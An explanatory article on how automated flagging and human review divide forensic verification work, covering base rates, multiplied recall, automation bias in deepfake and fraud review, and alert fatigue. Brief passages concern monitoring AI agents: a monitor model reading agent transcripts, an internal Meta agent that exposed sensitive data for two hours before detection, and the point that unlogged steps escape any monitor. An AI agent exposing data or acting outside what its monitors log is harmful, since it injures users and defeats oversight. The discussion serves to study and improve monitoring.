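# Dividing Work Between Automated Flagging and Human Judgment in Forensic Verification

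## What do flagging pipelines do, and how are their errors counted?

Forensic verification means deciding from traces whether something is what it seems, such as whether a video shows something that happened, whether a cardholder made a payment, or whether a burst of network traffic was an attack. Slides hosted by NIST, the US standards institute, define a trace as "any modification, subsequently observable, resulting from an event". The modification can be physical or digital, and it can be an absence, such as missing entries in a log. The field extends beyond the courtroom. The International Association of Forensic Sciences' 2021 Sydney Declaration, reproduced in *Science serving justice*, lists security incidents alongside crimes and litigation as events for forensic scientists to study.

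Organisations usually have far more material than people can read, so they build a pipeline. A machine marks items that may need attention, and a human reviewer examines the marked items and decides what they are. Each mark is called a flag, or alert.

### Four settings

In media forensics, examiners check whether an image, recording or video is authentic. They look at metadata, signs of editing, and the faint noise pattern that each camera sensor leaves in its pictures. Experts can spend hours on one contested video, so a platform that receives thousands of uploads an hour needs software to select which ones they should examine.

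Fraud review deals with payments, nearly all of which are legitimate. According to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, about 17.06 million (0.015%) of the 111.05 billion payments made with European cards in 2024 were fraudulent.

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers and network for attacks. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues) studied a nine-person SOC at a US supercomputing centre. The SOC's network monitoring tool raised between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day.

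The newest use of flagging pipelines is to review AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running code, editing files or moving money. Each agent leaves a transcript of its inputs, written reasoning, tool calls and their results. Companies can have another AI model, called a monitor, read the transcripts and flag suspicious ones. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) write in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that no mature infrastructure for this exists yet. They mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it.

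### One payment, stage by stage

The stages are easiest to see in card fraud, because *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes in detail a working system modelled on their industrial partner's.

When someone enters a card number in a web shop, automatic checks confirm within milliseconds that the card is active and has enough funds. The pipeline then applies blocking rules, which are simple if-then statements that investigators write by hand. The real rules are confidential, but one might deny any internet payment to an unsecured website. A payment that passes is authorised, so the rest of the pipeline deals with payments that have already gone through.

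Next the system looks up how much this customer usually spends, how many purchases they made that day, and where the last ones took place. In the flagging step, hand-written rules and a statistical model each score how likely the payment is to be fraudulent. A rule might give a score of 0.95 to a payment made less than an hour after one on another continent. A filter then keeps the riskiest payments, up to the number that investigators can check in a day. The score at the cut-off is the threshold, and in this design the investigators' capacity determines it.

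An investigator now begins the human review by opening the case and phoning the cardholder, and the review ends in a decision, "genuine" or "fraudulent". If the decision is "fraudulent", the action is to block the card and check its other recent payments. The label then goes back to the model as feedback, and the system typically retrains the model at the end of the day. The Fraud Detection Handbook puts the machine's scoring time at under a second and the investigation at days or weeks.

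Some pipelines act on alerts without human review. Since 2020, a router at the supercomputing centre has blocked the addresses behind some alerts in real time. Others flag in two steps. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of Anthropic's classifiers, which check its models' outputs for policy violations. A light check runs on all traffic, and a more compute-intensive analysis runs only on what the light check flags. This reduced the extra computation from 23% to about 1%.

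### The four measures, and a million items

Every item is either bad or harmless, and the machine either flags it or doesn't. The usual measures all come from counting those combinations.

- The base rate is the share of all items that are bad.
- Recall is the share of the bad items that a stage catches. The rest are misses.
- The false-positive rate is the share of the harmless items that the machine flags anyway.
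- Precision is the share of the flagged items that are bad.

The false-positive rate is easy to confuse with precision. Its denominator is all the harmless items in the stream, whereas the denominator for precision is all the items flagged for review.

Suppose a machine with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate screens 1,000,000 items, of which 100 are bad. It flags 90 of the bad items and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred of the 10,089 flagged items is bad. A second filter then keeps 80% of the flagged bad items and 1% of the flagged harmless ones. Finally, a reviewer recognises 90% of the remaining bad items and, to keep the arithmetic simple, never judges a harmless one to be bad.

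| After this stage | Bad items left | Harmless items left | Precision | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% | 100% |
| Machine | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 90% |
| Second filter | 72 | about 100 | about 42% | 72% |
| Reviewer | about 65 | 0 | 100% | about 65% |

Precision depends on the ratio of bad to harmless items left after filtering. That ratio starts at 1 to 9,999. The machine keeps 90% of the bad items and 1% of the harmless ones, which multiplies the ratio by 90, but only brings it to about 1 to 111. The second filter multiplies it by another 80.

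Of the roughly 35 bad items that go undetected, the machine misses 10, the filter 18 and the reviewer 7. The filter misses the most, but it also makes the review possible. At 12 alerts an hour, a reviewer would need about 840 hours to check all the alerts and about 14 to check those left after filtering.

A machine's precision depends on how common fraud is in the payments it checks. In the EBA and ECB figures, fraud made up 0.068% of remote card payments in 2024 and 0.003% of those made in person. The same hypothetical machine would have a precision of nearly 6% on remote payments and below 0.3% on in-person ones.

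Accuracy, the share of all items the machine gets right, is misleading here. The example machine is right about 99.0% of the time, but a machine that never flags anything is right 99.99% of the time. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, gives essentially this reason for dropping accuracy from intrusion detection, arguing that it gives the enormous number of correctly ignored items the same weight as the few attacks.

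Erbacher also found that researchers use the term "false alarm rate" for several different quantities. Most mean the false-positive rate, some mean the share of alerts that are false, and a few papers give a formula for the share of attacks missed. In the example, these three rates would be 1%, 99% and 10%. Erbacher found one survey that compared such figures across papers as if they measured the same thing, so it helps to check the denominator before relying on any figure with that name.

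### Axelsson's argument

In computer security, this point goes back to Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). A fuller journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, followed in 2000. The base-rate fallacy means ignoring how rare something is when judging a positive test for it. Axelsson's first example is a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

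Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each touching about ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of them bad. Even a detector that catches both needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If the rate rises to 1 in 1,000, there are about 100 false alarms a day and two real ones, so precision is about 2%. Recall matters much less. At the stricter rate, cutting it from 100% to 70% lowers precision only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits an intrusion detector much more than the ability to recognise attacks does.

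The arithmetic is not in dispute, but the inputs are less certain. Axelsson called the base rate subjective and had no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer would tolerate, so he relied on studies of control rooms in power stations and factories. Several of the published detectors he compared with the requirement had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high. A few came close to meeting it, but on test data that may not resemble a live network.

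Later teams ran into the problem in practice. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a model trained to spot malicious commands. It produced far more false positives than its developers expected, and they traced the excess to the base rate. They advise accepting the false positives, since they would rather have analysts sift through them than miss an attack.

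Leaving humans to sort out the false positives works only when there are few enough to review. Erbacher considers a network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day, a detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of packets, and analysts who each clear 12 alerts an hour. That would produce about 443,000 false positives an hour and require nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift. The calculation is a bit unfair to real security operations centers, since no one would send each packet to a person separately. Erbacher concedes that counting by session gives a less drastic result and that later filtering might remove most of the load.

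Real alert data also show how much precision depends on what counts as "bad". Yang and colleagues had 115.6 million alerts from about four years and could tie only 0.01% of them to attacks that succeeded. At least 27% came from attacks that failed. If those also count as bad, precision rises from 0.01% to about 27%. Another 49% were benign triggers, where the rule matched what it was written to match but the behaviour had a legitimate explanation. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, in *99% False Positives*, found that practitioners attribute most of their false positives to such cases. Benign triggers count as false positives here because they are harmless but take up a reviewer's time, even if the rule's designer would object.

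Recall should measure the share of attacks caught rather than the share of alerts. In one break-in that Yang and colleagues reconstructed, a single compromised server set off more than a thousand alerts, and a reviewer could have overlooked nearly all of them and still caught the attack.

### Why recall multiplies

In the worked example, the pipeline finds about 65 of 100 bad items because 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648. In general, end-to-end recall also depends on coverage, the share of bad items that leave any trace in the collected data. It equals coverage multiplied by the recall of each stage, measured on the bad items that reach that stage. Since no factor can exceed 1, end-to-end recall can't be higher than the recall of the weakest stage.

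People forget coverage because the pipeline's own records don't reveal it. Yang and colleagues could check it roughly, since they had separate forensic reports on the attacks that succeeded. Of the 11 that fell within the period of their alert data, 4 could not be detected from the network alerts. Eleven is a small sample, but if the example pipeline's logs covered only seven in eleven bad items, its end-to-end recall would drop from 65% to 41%, even with every machine and reviewer performing as before. With AI agents, someone has to decide how much to log, because logging every step is expensive. Srikumar and Nguyen sensibly recommend fuller monitoring for high-stakes agents and less elsewhere, but no later stage can flag a step that wasn't logged.

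Published results for a later stage cover only the items that earlier stages passed on. Roelofs et al. (2024) tested a filter on alert data from a company with more than 50,000 employees, and it kept all 592 known attacks with only 2 false positives. That is an excellent result for a second stage, but it covers only attacks that had already raised an alert. Likewise, the example reviewer's 90% comes from 72 items that a machine had flagged and a filter had kept, so it can't be used to predict how the same person would do on the 28 that never arrived.

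When each stage is measured separately on the same 100 bad items, the number that remain flagged after both stages depends on how much the stages' misses overlap. For example, the machine might miss 10 items and the filter, tested alone, might miss 20. If the machine's 10 are all among the filter's 20, 80 items remain flagged. If there is no overlap, 70 do. Multiplying the two stages' success rates gives 72, so in a chain like this, shared misses make the multiplied figure slightly too pessimistic.

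A second detector is also less useful as a backup when it misses the same items as the first. Two detectors that each catch 90% of bad items would together let through 1 in 100 if their misses were unrelated, but 10 in 100 if they missed the same items, in which case the second detector adds nothing.

The other place is the test set. Suppose the stream holds another 50 bad items of a kind that nobody knows about and no stage detects. The test set contains none of them because it is made of known cases. Each stage therefore still scores well and the calculated recall stays at 65%, while the true recall is 65 out of 150, or 43%.

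This can easily happen, because a pipeline's output helps determine the labels used to judge it. In the card system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, investigators check only a few payments, and the system records the others as genuine if no cardholder disputes them within a period such as a month. A fraud that both the model and the customer overlooked then goes into the training data as an honest payment. Security teams have a similar problem. In *Ruling the Unruly*, Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues (2025) analysed about 30 million alerts and 42 incidents from two organisations over 390 days. They treated the number of missed incidents as zero because the security operations centre (SOC) believed, from its dealings with customers, that it had missed none. The SOC may have been right, but an intrusion that neither it nor the customer noticed would have left the same record.

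## Do people judge evidence better with a machine's verdict?

The worked example above assumed a fixed 90% success rate for the reviewer, as if the machine's verdict had no effect on the reviewer's judgment. In most real pipelines, the reviewer sees a score, a label or a ranked list before forming a view. On average, this makes people more accurate than they are alone. But when the machine is more accurate than the person, the two together usually do worse than the machine alone, and a wrong verdict can lead people to abandon a correct answer.

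### Different mistakes

A human reviewer, like a backup detector, helps most when they make different mistakes from the machine. Deepfakes, which are images, videos or recordings that AI has generated or altered, make a good test because researchers know which items are fake.

*Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) compared 200 people with 95 deepfake detectors. Half of the people watched clips from DF40, a benchmark built on YouTube footage in which most faces look straight at the camera. The other half watched clips from CharadesDF, a new set for which volunteers filmed themselves at home on their phones, doing things like drinking coffee or opening a closet. The researchers then ran face-swapping tools over the footage. Each set had 1,000 videos, half of them fake, and each person rated 60.

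On DF40, the average person was right 74.3% of the time and the average detector 61.0%. On the phone videos, people scored 78.4% and detectors 53.7%, barely better than chance.

The average of 95 detectors is a harsh standard, since nobody would deploy the average one. This objection is partly fair for DF40, where the detectors' scores varied widely. On the phone videos, nearly all of them scored around 50%, so picking a better one from the same collection wouldn't have helped much.

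The researchers then averaged each video's ratings, separately for people and detectors, and looked for videos on which a group's average was badly wrong. People had 19 such failures on DF40, 14 of them fakes that they took for real, and 8 on the phone videos, all fakes. The detectors had 8 across the two sets, all real videos that they scored as fake. No video was a failure for both groups.

The lack of overlap is unsurprising. With 19 failures on one side and one on the other, among about 1,000 videos, chance would almost never put both on the same video. Postiglione and colleagues' statistics show that the errors are independent, meaning that a failure by one group does not help predict whether the other will fail. Averaging the two groups' judgments requires only this independence.

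In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that an algorithm outperformed students at identifying AI-generated faces, but students did better on videos. In the first study, 2,203 students each rated 200 faces, half of them AI-generated. The students got 49% right, compared with 97% for the better of two algorithms, and recognised 67% of the real faces but only 31% of the generated ones. In the second study, 1,901 students rated 70 short videos and got 63% right, compared with 49% for the better of two video detectors. The students mistook half of the fake videos for real ones, while the detector labelled 86% of the real videos fake.

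The choice of detector matters too much to conclude that machines should check pictures and people should check videos. The video detectors had never trained on the Deepfake Detection Challenge dataset, which the clips came from. In *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds*, Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2021) tested the model that had won the challenge on 50 other videos from the same dataset. It got 80% right, while the viewers they recruited got 66%.

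Faked speech shows the effect of familiarity more directly. In *Warning*, a study of speech deepfakes, detectors separated fake from genuine clips perfectly when the material resembled their training data. On unfamiliar material, they did worse than chance. Given one genuine clip and one fake, they would score the genuine one as more suspicious about three times in four, while people would correctly identify the fake about three times in four. An earlier comparison, *Deepfake detection* (2020), also found that algorithms struggled with fake videos that people could spot very easily.

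Evidence in a real dispute is likely to be unfamiliar in this way. In early 2025 a US judge asked Postiglione's team to make a deepfake from a video of him chopping wood. The camera moved and zoomed, the face was often partly out of view, and the algorithms failed to classify the deepfake correctly.

### What averaging can and can't fix

Suppose a person and a detector each score a video from 0 (certainly real) to 1 (certainly fake), and a score above 0.5 counts as fake. The numbers below are invented.

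| Video | Truth | Person | Detector | Average | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished face swap | Fake | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | Right |
| Shaky phone clip | Real | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 | Right |
| Very blurry face swap | Fake | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | Wrong |
| Lip-synced politician | Fake | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.36 | Wrong |

In the first two rows, one judge is wrong but the other is right by a wider margin, so the average is right. In the third row, both judges make the same mistake, so the average is wrong too. In the last row, one judge is right, but the detector is wrong by a wider margin, so the average is wrong. Averaging therefore corrects an error only when the other judge doesn't share it and the wrong judge is the less certain of the two.

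People in the Postiglione study were considerably more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. On DF40, their confidence averaged 0.87 for right answers and 0.74 for wrong ones, on a scale from 0.5 to 1. The detectors averaged 0.85 and 0.81, so a detector's confidence was little help in judging whether its answer was right.

Combining the two groups' averages in equal parts gave these results:

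| Share of videos judged correctly | DF40 | Phone videos |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 74.3% | 78.4% |
| Average detector | 61.0% | 53.7% |
| People's ratings averaged | 89.0% | 92.8% |
| Detectors' scores averaged | 86.9% | 60.7% |
| Both groups combined | 94.1% | 92.4% |

Combining people's averaged ratings with the detectors' averaged score did five points better than people's ratings alone on DF40, and equally well on the phone videos. It's perhaps surprising that the combination did no worse on the phone videos, because the detectors' averaged score was wrong on 39% of them. But most of those wrong scores were near the middle of the scale, so a confident human average outweighed them. The combination had no badly wrong scores on either set.

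Most of the improvement over a single viewer came from having more viewers. With 100 people rating 60 videos each, a set of 1,000 gets about six ratings per video, and averaging those added nearly 15 points on both sets. Few organisations can put six reviewers on every item. One reviewer plus a detector would cost less, but the study's main comparison doesn't include that pairing.

### What changes when people see the verdict

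In that experiment, nobody saw anyone else's answer, and a formula combined the answers. In most workplaces, the reviewer sees the machine's score and decides how much weight to give it.

Groh and colleagues had viewers watch a video and move a slider to show how confident they were that it was fake. Viewers then saw the model's estimate and could move the slider again. They adjusted their answer in 24% of trials and switched between "real" and "fake" in 12%. Accuracy among the recruited viewers rose from 66% to 73%.

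The model's advice helped, but the model alone had scored 80% on the same videos. For those 50 clips, relying on the model alone would have been more accurate than relying on individual viewers who had seen its advice. Averaging many viewers' revised answers did beat the model, which is the basis for the paper's claim that people and machine together outperform either alone.

The gain also depended on the model being right. On the 40 videos it classified correctly, viewers improved by about 10 points. On the 10 where it was wrong or undecided, they got about 3 points worse. The largest drop, 18 points, was on a very blurry fake that the model rated 28% likely to be fake.

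The model's confident errors misled some viewers of two extra videos, deepfakes of Kim Jong-un and Vladimir Putin. Viewers could draw on outside knowledge, such as whether either leader would be speaking English. The model put the chance of a fake at 2% for the Kim video and 8% for the Putin video. After viewers saw these estimates, the share who answered correctly fell from 56% to 34% for Kim and from 70% to 55% for Putin.

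This is automation bias, which means following a machine's output when other available evidence should have outweighed it. Roughly, if every machine error took away 18 points, about the average of those two, and every correct verdict added 10, the machine would have to be right nearly two thirds of the time for its advice to help. The average detector in the Postiglione study was right less often than that on phone videos. The 18 comes from only two clips, and many machine errors are less confident than these were, so the real threshold is probably lower.

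People can judge evidence less accurately with a wrong verdict from a machine than with no verdict. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* describes experiments in which people compared pairs of faces, with labels of the kind an automatic passport gate might produce. Some labels were right, some were wrong, and some marked the case as unresolved. People were generally more accurate on the unresolved pairs than on the wrongly labelled ones.

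In an online experiment with 400 participants, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of AI Performance, Risk Perception, and Trust on Human Dependence*, found that reliance on a deepfake detector varied with the risk people perceived and with what the detector predicted. In Fu and Hanaki (2024), *Do People Rely on ChatGPT More Than Their Peers*, students estimated how much of a news article a human had written, then received advice. They gave ChatGPT's advice more weight than that of other students. This helped because ChatGPT's estimates were better, and the gains came mainly when people relied on good advice. An instruction to trust the machine "appropriately" is hard to follow because a reviewer facing a single case usually can't tell whether the advice is good.

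### Shortlists of lookalikes

A machine can influence a judgment without giving a verdict. Face and fingerprint systems search a large database and return the closest candidates, and a person decides whether any is a match.

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested this step with real passport photographs in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*. Australian passport officers use such searches to catch people applying for a second passport under another name. For each applicant, the software picked the most similar faces from a database of over a million, and participants saw eight of them. In half the cases, one of the eight was an older photo of the applicant.

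Officers who did these checks as part of their daily work got 48.1% right, and untrained people got 47.6% right. Years of employment made no detectable difference. Both groups did worse than someone who always answered "no match", who would score 50% but never catch a fraud.

Seven specialist examiners did much better, at 69.1%. They picked the wrong face less often, but when the applicant was in the list they were as likely as everyone else to say there was no match. The study can't show whether training made them better or people with a talent for faces ended up in the job. Individual officers' scores ranged from 20% to 85%, so White and colleagues suggest choosing staff by testing them. A follow-up, *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, examined which staff should do the checks and how to select them.

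The software seems to have made the task harder. In an earlier experiment with line-ups of ten faces, people made errors about 30% of the time. Those photos were all taken on the same day, whereas the passport photos were taken years apart. But ageing doesn't seem to explain all of the difference, because it should only matter when the right person is in the list, and participants also did badly when the right person was absent. White and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the size of the search, since searching a million faces turns up far more convincing lookalikes than a researcher can find in a small pool. The software is working as intended, but it leaves people with unusually hard comparisons.

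The tests were also easier than real checks in that fraud is rarer in practice. One estimate puts fraudulent passport applications at about 1 in 400, and people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

Examiners' decisions can depend on the order of a candidate list as well as its contents. For *The Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (2012), Dror, Wertheim and colleagues added 3,680 computer-generated candidate lists to the normal casework of 23 fingerprint examiners and varied the position of the true match. Examiners were more likely to make false identifications near the top of the list, even when the true match was further down. Its position also affected how often they wrongly excluded it or called it inconclusive.

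The best-known error of this kind followed the Madrid train bombings of March 2004. Spanish police had recovered a fingerprint from a bag of detonators, and an FBI computer search returned 20 candidates. Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, was fourth. An FBI examiner declared a match, two colleagues agreed, and the FBI arrested Mayfield in May. He spent two weeks in custody before Spanish police matched the print to another man.

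The computer ranked three candidates above Mayfield, so the examiners weren't simply accepting its first choice. The US Justice Department's Inspector General reviewed the case in 2006 and pointed to the unusual similarity of the two prints, which a search of a very large database makes more likely. The review also found that after seeing Mayfield's print, the examiners began to find its features in the blurred one from Madrid. The colleagues who checked the match already knew the first examiner's conclusion, so their agreement added less evidence than three separate opinions would have.

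### Scores and explanations in fraud review

Showing reviewers the reasons behind a score might help them tell when to trust it. Two experiments tested this with the same three professional fraud analysts at a large online retailer. The analysts reviewed medium-risk payments, which the retailer's model neither approves nor declines automatically. They worked first with the payment details alone, then with the model's score added, and finally with the score and an explanation. The explanation listed the six features that had moved the score most, in red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it.

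In the first experiment in *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) found that the model's score made analysts faster but less accurate. Average time fell from 59.5 to 44.6 seconds, and accuracy from 62% to 51%. Adding explanations raised accuracy to between 57% and 60%, still below the 62% analysts achieved without the model.

But half of the payments in that experiment were fraudulent, far more than the analysts normally saw. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated it with the real rate for that band, 15%, in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022). They used 500 payments per condition and let analysts escalate a doubtful payment to a senior colleague, as they could at work. They also measured how much revenue the mistakes would cost.

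| What analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Honest payments wrongly declined | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 79.2 s |
| Details and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 51.3 s |
| Details, score and a real explanation (three methods) | 80.9–83.2% | 38.4–40.5% | 8.0–12.1% | 57.7–67.3 s |
| Details, score and a random explanation | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 56.3 s |

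This time, analysts who saw the score caught the same share of the fraud and turned away fewer honest customers. The financial benefit was too small to distinguish from chance, because letting a fraud through costs the retailer more than declining a good payment. Accuracy is again a poor measure of performance, because approving every payment would have been right 85% of the time.

The time saving is also smaller than it looks. The averages include a 600-second penalty for each escalated payment, to represent the senior colleague's work. Analysts escalated 5.9% of payments without the score and 2.2% with it, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved. The analysts' own time fell only from about 44 seconds to 38. Most of the saving therefore came from analysts feeling sure enough to decide more payments alone, which is a benefit only if their confidence was justified.

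Explanations slowed the analysts down and did not significantly improve their decisions. They did make analysts more confident, who said they were sure of 27% to 36% of their decisions with real explanations, compared with 24% with the score alone. The random explanations listed features chosen without regard to the score. Analysts rated this information much lower, so they noticed a problem with it, but their decisions were about as good as with real explanations.

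An explanation can therefore make a reviewer more confident without making them more accurate. The same worry applies when an AI monitor reads the reasoning of the agent it's checking.

The different share of fraud in the two samples doesn't by itself explain why the score hurt in one experiment and helped in the other. If half of the payments in the second experiment had been fraudulent and the analysts had made errors at the same rates, they would still have done better with the score, by roughly 69% to 65%. The unnatural mix in the first experiment may have changed how analysts behaved, or its result may be partly noise, since it rests on 200 payments per condition. Both experiments also ran the conditions in a fixed order, so practice could explain some of the gain in speed. Three analysts are too few to settle how much a score helps in general, but there's little sign in either experiment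 that this style of explanation is worth the extra reading.

### When the pair beats the better judge

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together.

People and machines together did clearly better than people alone, by an average of roughly 0.64 standard deviations, which is a medium to large effect. They did slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with an average effect of −0.23.

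The second average hides a split. When people were better than the AI, combining them beat both, with an effect of +0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made things worse than the AI alone, with an effect of −0.54. Two tasks from a single study in the collection show the pattern:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
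| Identifying birds in photos | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In over 95% of the systems, a person received the AI's input and made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the machine. This fits the other evidence. Groh's viewers did worse than the model on ordinary clips, and with its help they did better than they had alone but still worse than the model, as happened with the hotel reviews.

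Across the whole collection, showing an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference. This agrees with the fraud experiments and makes it less likely that those three analysts were unusual.

The −0.23 is limited evidence about the value of human review, partly because the individual results vary enormously. "The better of the two" is also a demanding standard, because the researchers identified the winner after seeing the results. Some experiments used as few as 15 images, so some winners may have won partly by luck. An organisation has to choose a judge before seeing the results, and the best judge can change from one kind of item to the next. Groh's model was better than most viewers on unknown actors and worse than most on world leaders.

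If the law or company policy requires a person to decide, the relevant comparison is with a person working without the machine, and the machine's help is usually worth having. If the machine could decide alone, someone should check that the reviewer is improving its decisions. The experiments end in mid-2023, and the unfavourable half of the split applies to any task at which AI has since overtaken people.

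In nearly all of these experiments, the person and the machine both judged the whole item. Only three assigned them separate parts of the task in advance. The average effect in those three was positive, at 0.22, but with so few experiments it could easily be chance. Dividing the work may still be more promising than sharing every decision.

### Judging first

Another option is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's. The FBI adopted a similar rule for fingerprint examiners after the Mayfield case. It requires them to document the features of a crime-scene print before looking at a suspect's, so that they can't unknowingly copy features from one to the other.

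There is little direct evidence that the order of human judgment and machine advice matters. Fu and Hanaki report that Yin and colleagues (2025) found physicians diagnosed best when AI advice came after their own initial diagnosis, and worst with no AI advice. Groh's viewers and Fu and Hanaki's students all judged first. Groh's experiment had no group that saw the model's score from the start, so it can't show how much judging first helped.

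Judging before seeing the machine's verdict doesn't fully protect people from its errors. The viewers who abandoned their correct answers about Kim and Putin had committed to them a few seconds earlier. If the final answer replaces the first, a confident machine error can still end up in the result.

The reviewer's first answer is more useful if the system records it. Because that answer is independent of the machine's, a formula can average the two, as in the Postiglione study. When the two disagree, the case can go to a second reviewer who has seen neither. Over time, the organisation can also count how often reviewers switch from wrong to right and from right to wrong, which is the only way to learn whether the machine's advice helps its own staff.

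If reviewers see only flagged items, that first judgment can't be fully independent, because they know the machine flagged each one even when its score is hidden. Mixing in some unflagged items would make the machine's verdict harder to infer, but would give reviewers more items to check.

Groh's viewers took a median of 22 seconds to judge a video and 3 more to reconsider it after seeing the model's estimate, so the second step added little time to judging alone. Judging first adds more time when compared with seeing the score from the start, because the reviewer gives up the time the score would have saved. In the experiment by Jesus and colleagues, reviewers took 15 seconds longer per payment without the score, or a third more time, which adds up to a little over four hours for 1,000 payments.

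When a contested video will take an expert hours anyway, writing down a first opinion adds very little time, so it makes sense to require it every time. For routine payments, a random sample would be enough. Hiding the score on one payment in twenty would add about 13 minutes of work per 1,000 payments and would let the organisation keep comparing its reviewers' performance with and without the machine.

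## What do frequent false alarms do to reviewers?

In most of the experiments described so far, people judged a few dozen items, and a large share of those items were bad. A reviewer at work may face hundreds of alerts in a shift, nearly all of them harmless. Security teams call the resulting decline in attention and care alert fatigue, but the term covers three separate problems. Reviewers may have too little time for each alert. They may stop trusting a tool that has often been wrong. They may also overlook bad items because those items are rare, even when they have enough time and want to find them.

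These problems need different solutions. Hiring more analysts lets them spend more time on each alert, but it doesn't make a bad rule's alerts more believable or attacks more common.

### Too little time

Yang and colleagues studied a security operations center where nine people received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. If all nine did nothing but read alerts for eight hours, they would have about 11 seconds for each one on the quietest day and 2 seconds on the busiest.

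Analysts leave most alerts unopened and use rules of thumb to choose which ones to open. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 58% of practitioners said they processed alerts using their knowledge of normal network activity, and 47% said they went by the tool's severity rating. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a review of 119 publications, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) add that overloaded analysts write blanket rules to suppress alerts. These habits save time, but analysts may never look at an attack that the tool rates as minor.

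Having too little time can also make people misjudge the alerts they do open, though there is less evidence for this. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 analysts at a European SOC 30 minutes to judge six cases. Eleven used the full half hour, and most said it was too short. The analysts judged 83% of the cases correctly, but time pressure led analysts to fix on the first clue they found.

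In an earlier exercise by Kersten and colleagues, described in the same paper, four analysts took a median of 10 minutes per alert and got 36 of 40 right. That fits the idea that time helps, but the alerts and analysts were different, Kersten's group was also trying out a new investigation tool, and neither team varied the time limit. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load* cites better evidence from earlier research on email, which found that people make better decisions when they have ample time.

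### Learned distrust

Each false alarm gives a reviewer some reason to expect the next alarm from the same source to be false. This is sensible up to a point. If one in 100 alerts from a rule is real, an analyst who assumes they are all false will be right 99 times out of 100. But the one real alert may matter more than all the others, and the analyst may also start to doubt better rules in the same tool.

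The analysts whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed began with the tools they trusted. They took alerts seriously when they had written the rule themselves for the network they were protecting, or when the rule combined evidence from several systems. They had little respect for commercial tools that raised an alarm without giving a reason. One said that when a description was vague, analysts might take no action because they could not tell whether there was an attack.

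The best-known example is the theft of customers' card data from the US retailer Target in 2013. A $1.6 million malware detection system that Target had installed months earlier detected the intruders' software and raised an alarm. A team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Target's security operations centre in Minneapolis, which did nothing. The system could have deleted the malware automatically, but staff had turned that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the Minneapolis team may have been sceptical of the alarm. That is plausible, but a single case can't show whether distrust, workload or something else was to blame.

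Few controlled experiments have tested how frequent false alarms affect reviewers. *Cry Wolf* (2020) cites research in which human operators performed worse when false alarms were frequent and real events were rare, but it found few quantitative experiments with security analysts. The paper presents a platform built to run such experiments with real alarms from a university's network.

Even a good experiment of this kind has trouble isolating the effect of distrust. When most alarms are false, real ones are also rare, and rarity alone causes reviewers to miss things even when there is no alarm to distrust. One clue that distrust is involved is doubt about a particular tool, as in the interviews.

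### Rare targets

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching for a target missed 7% of targets when one was present half of the time and 30% when one was present 1% of the time. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and US airport screeners are also susceptible to this effect.

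The rarity of each kind of target also seems to matter. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed a very large number of searches by players looking for 78 illegal items in a game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If the same holds for security alerts, an analyst who catches common attacks every day could still miss a rare one.

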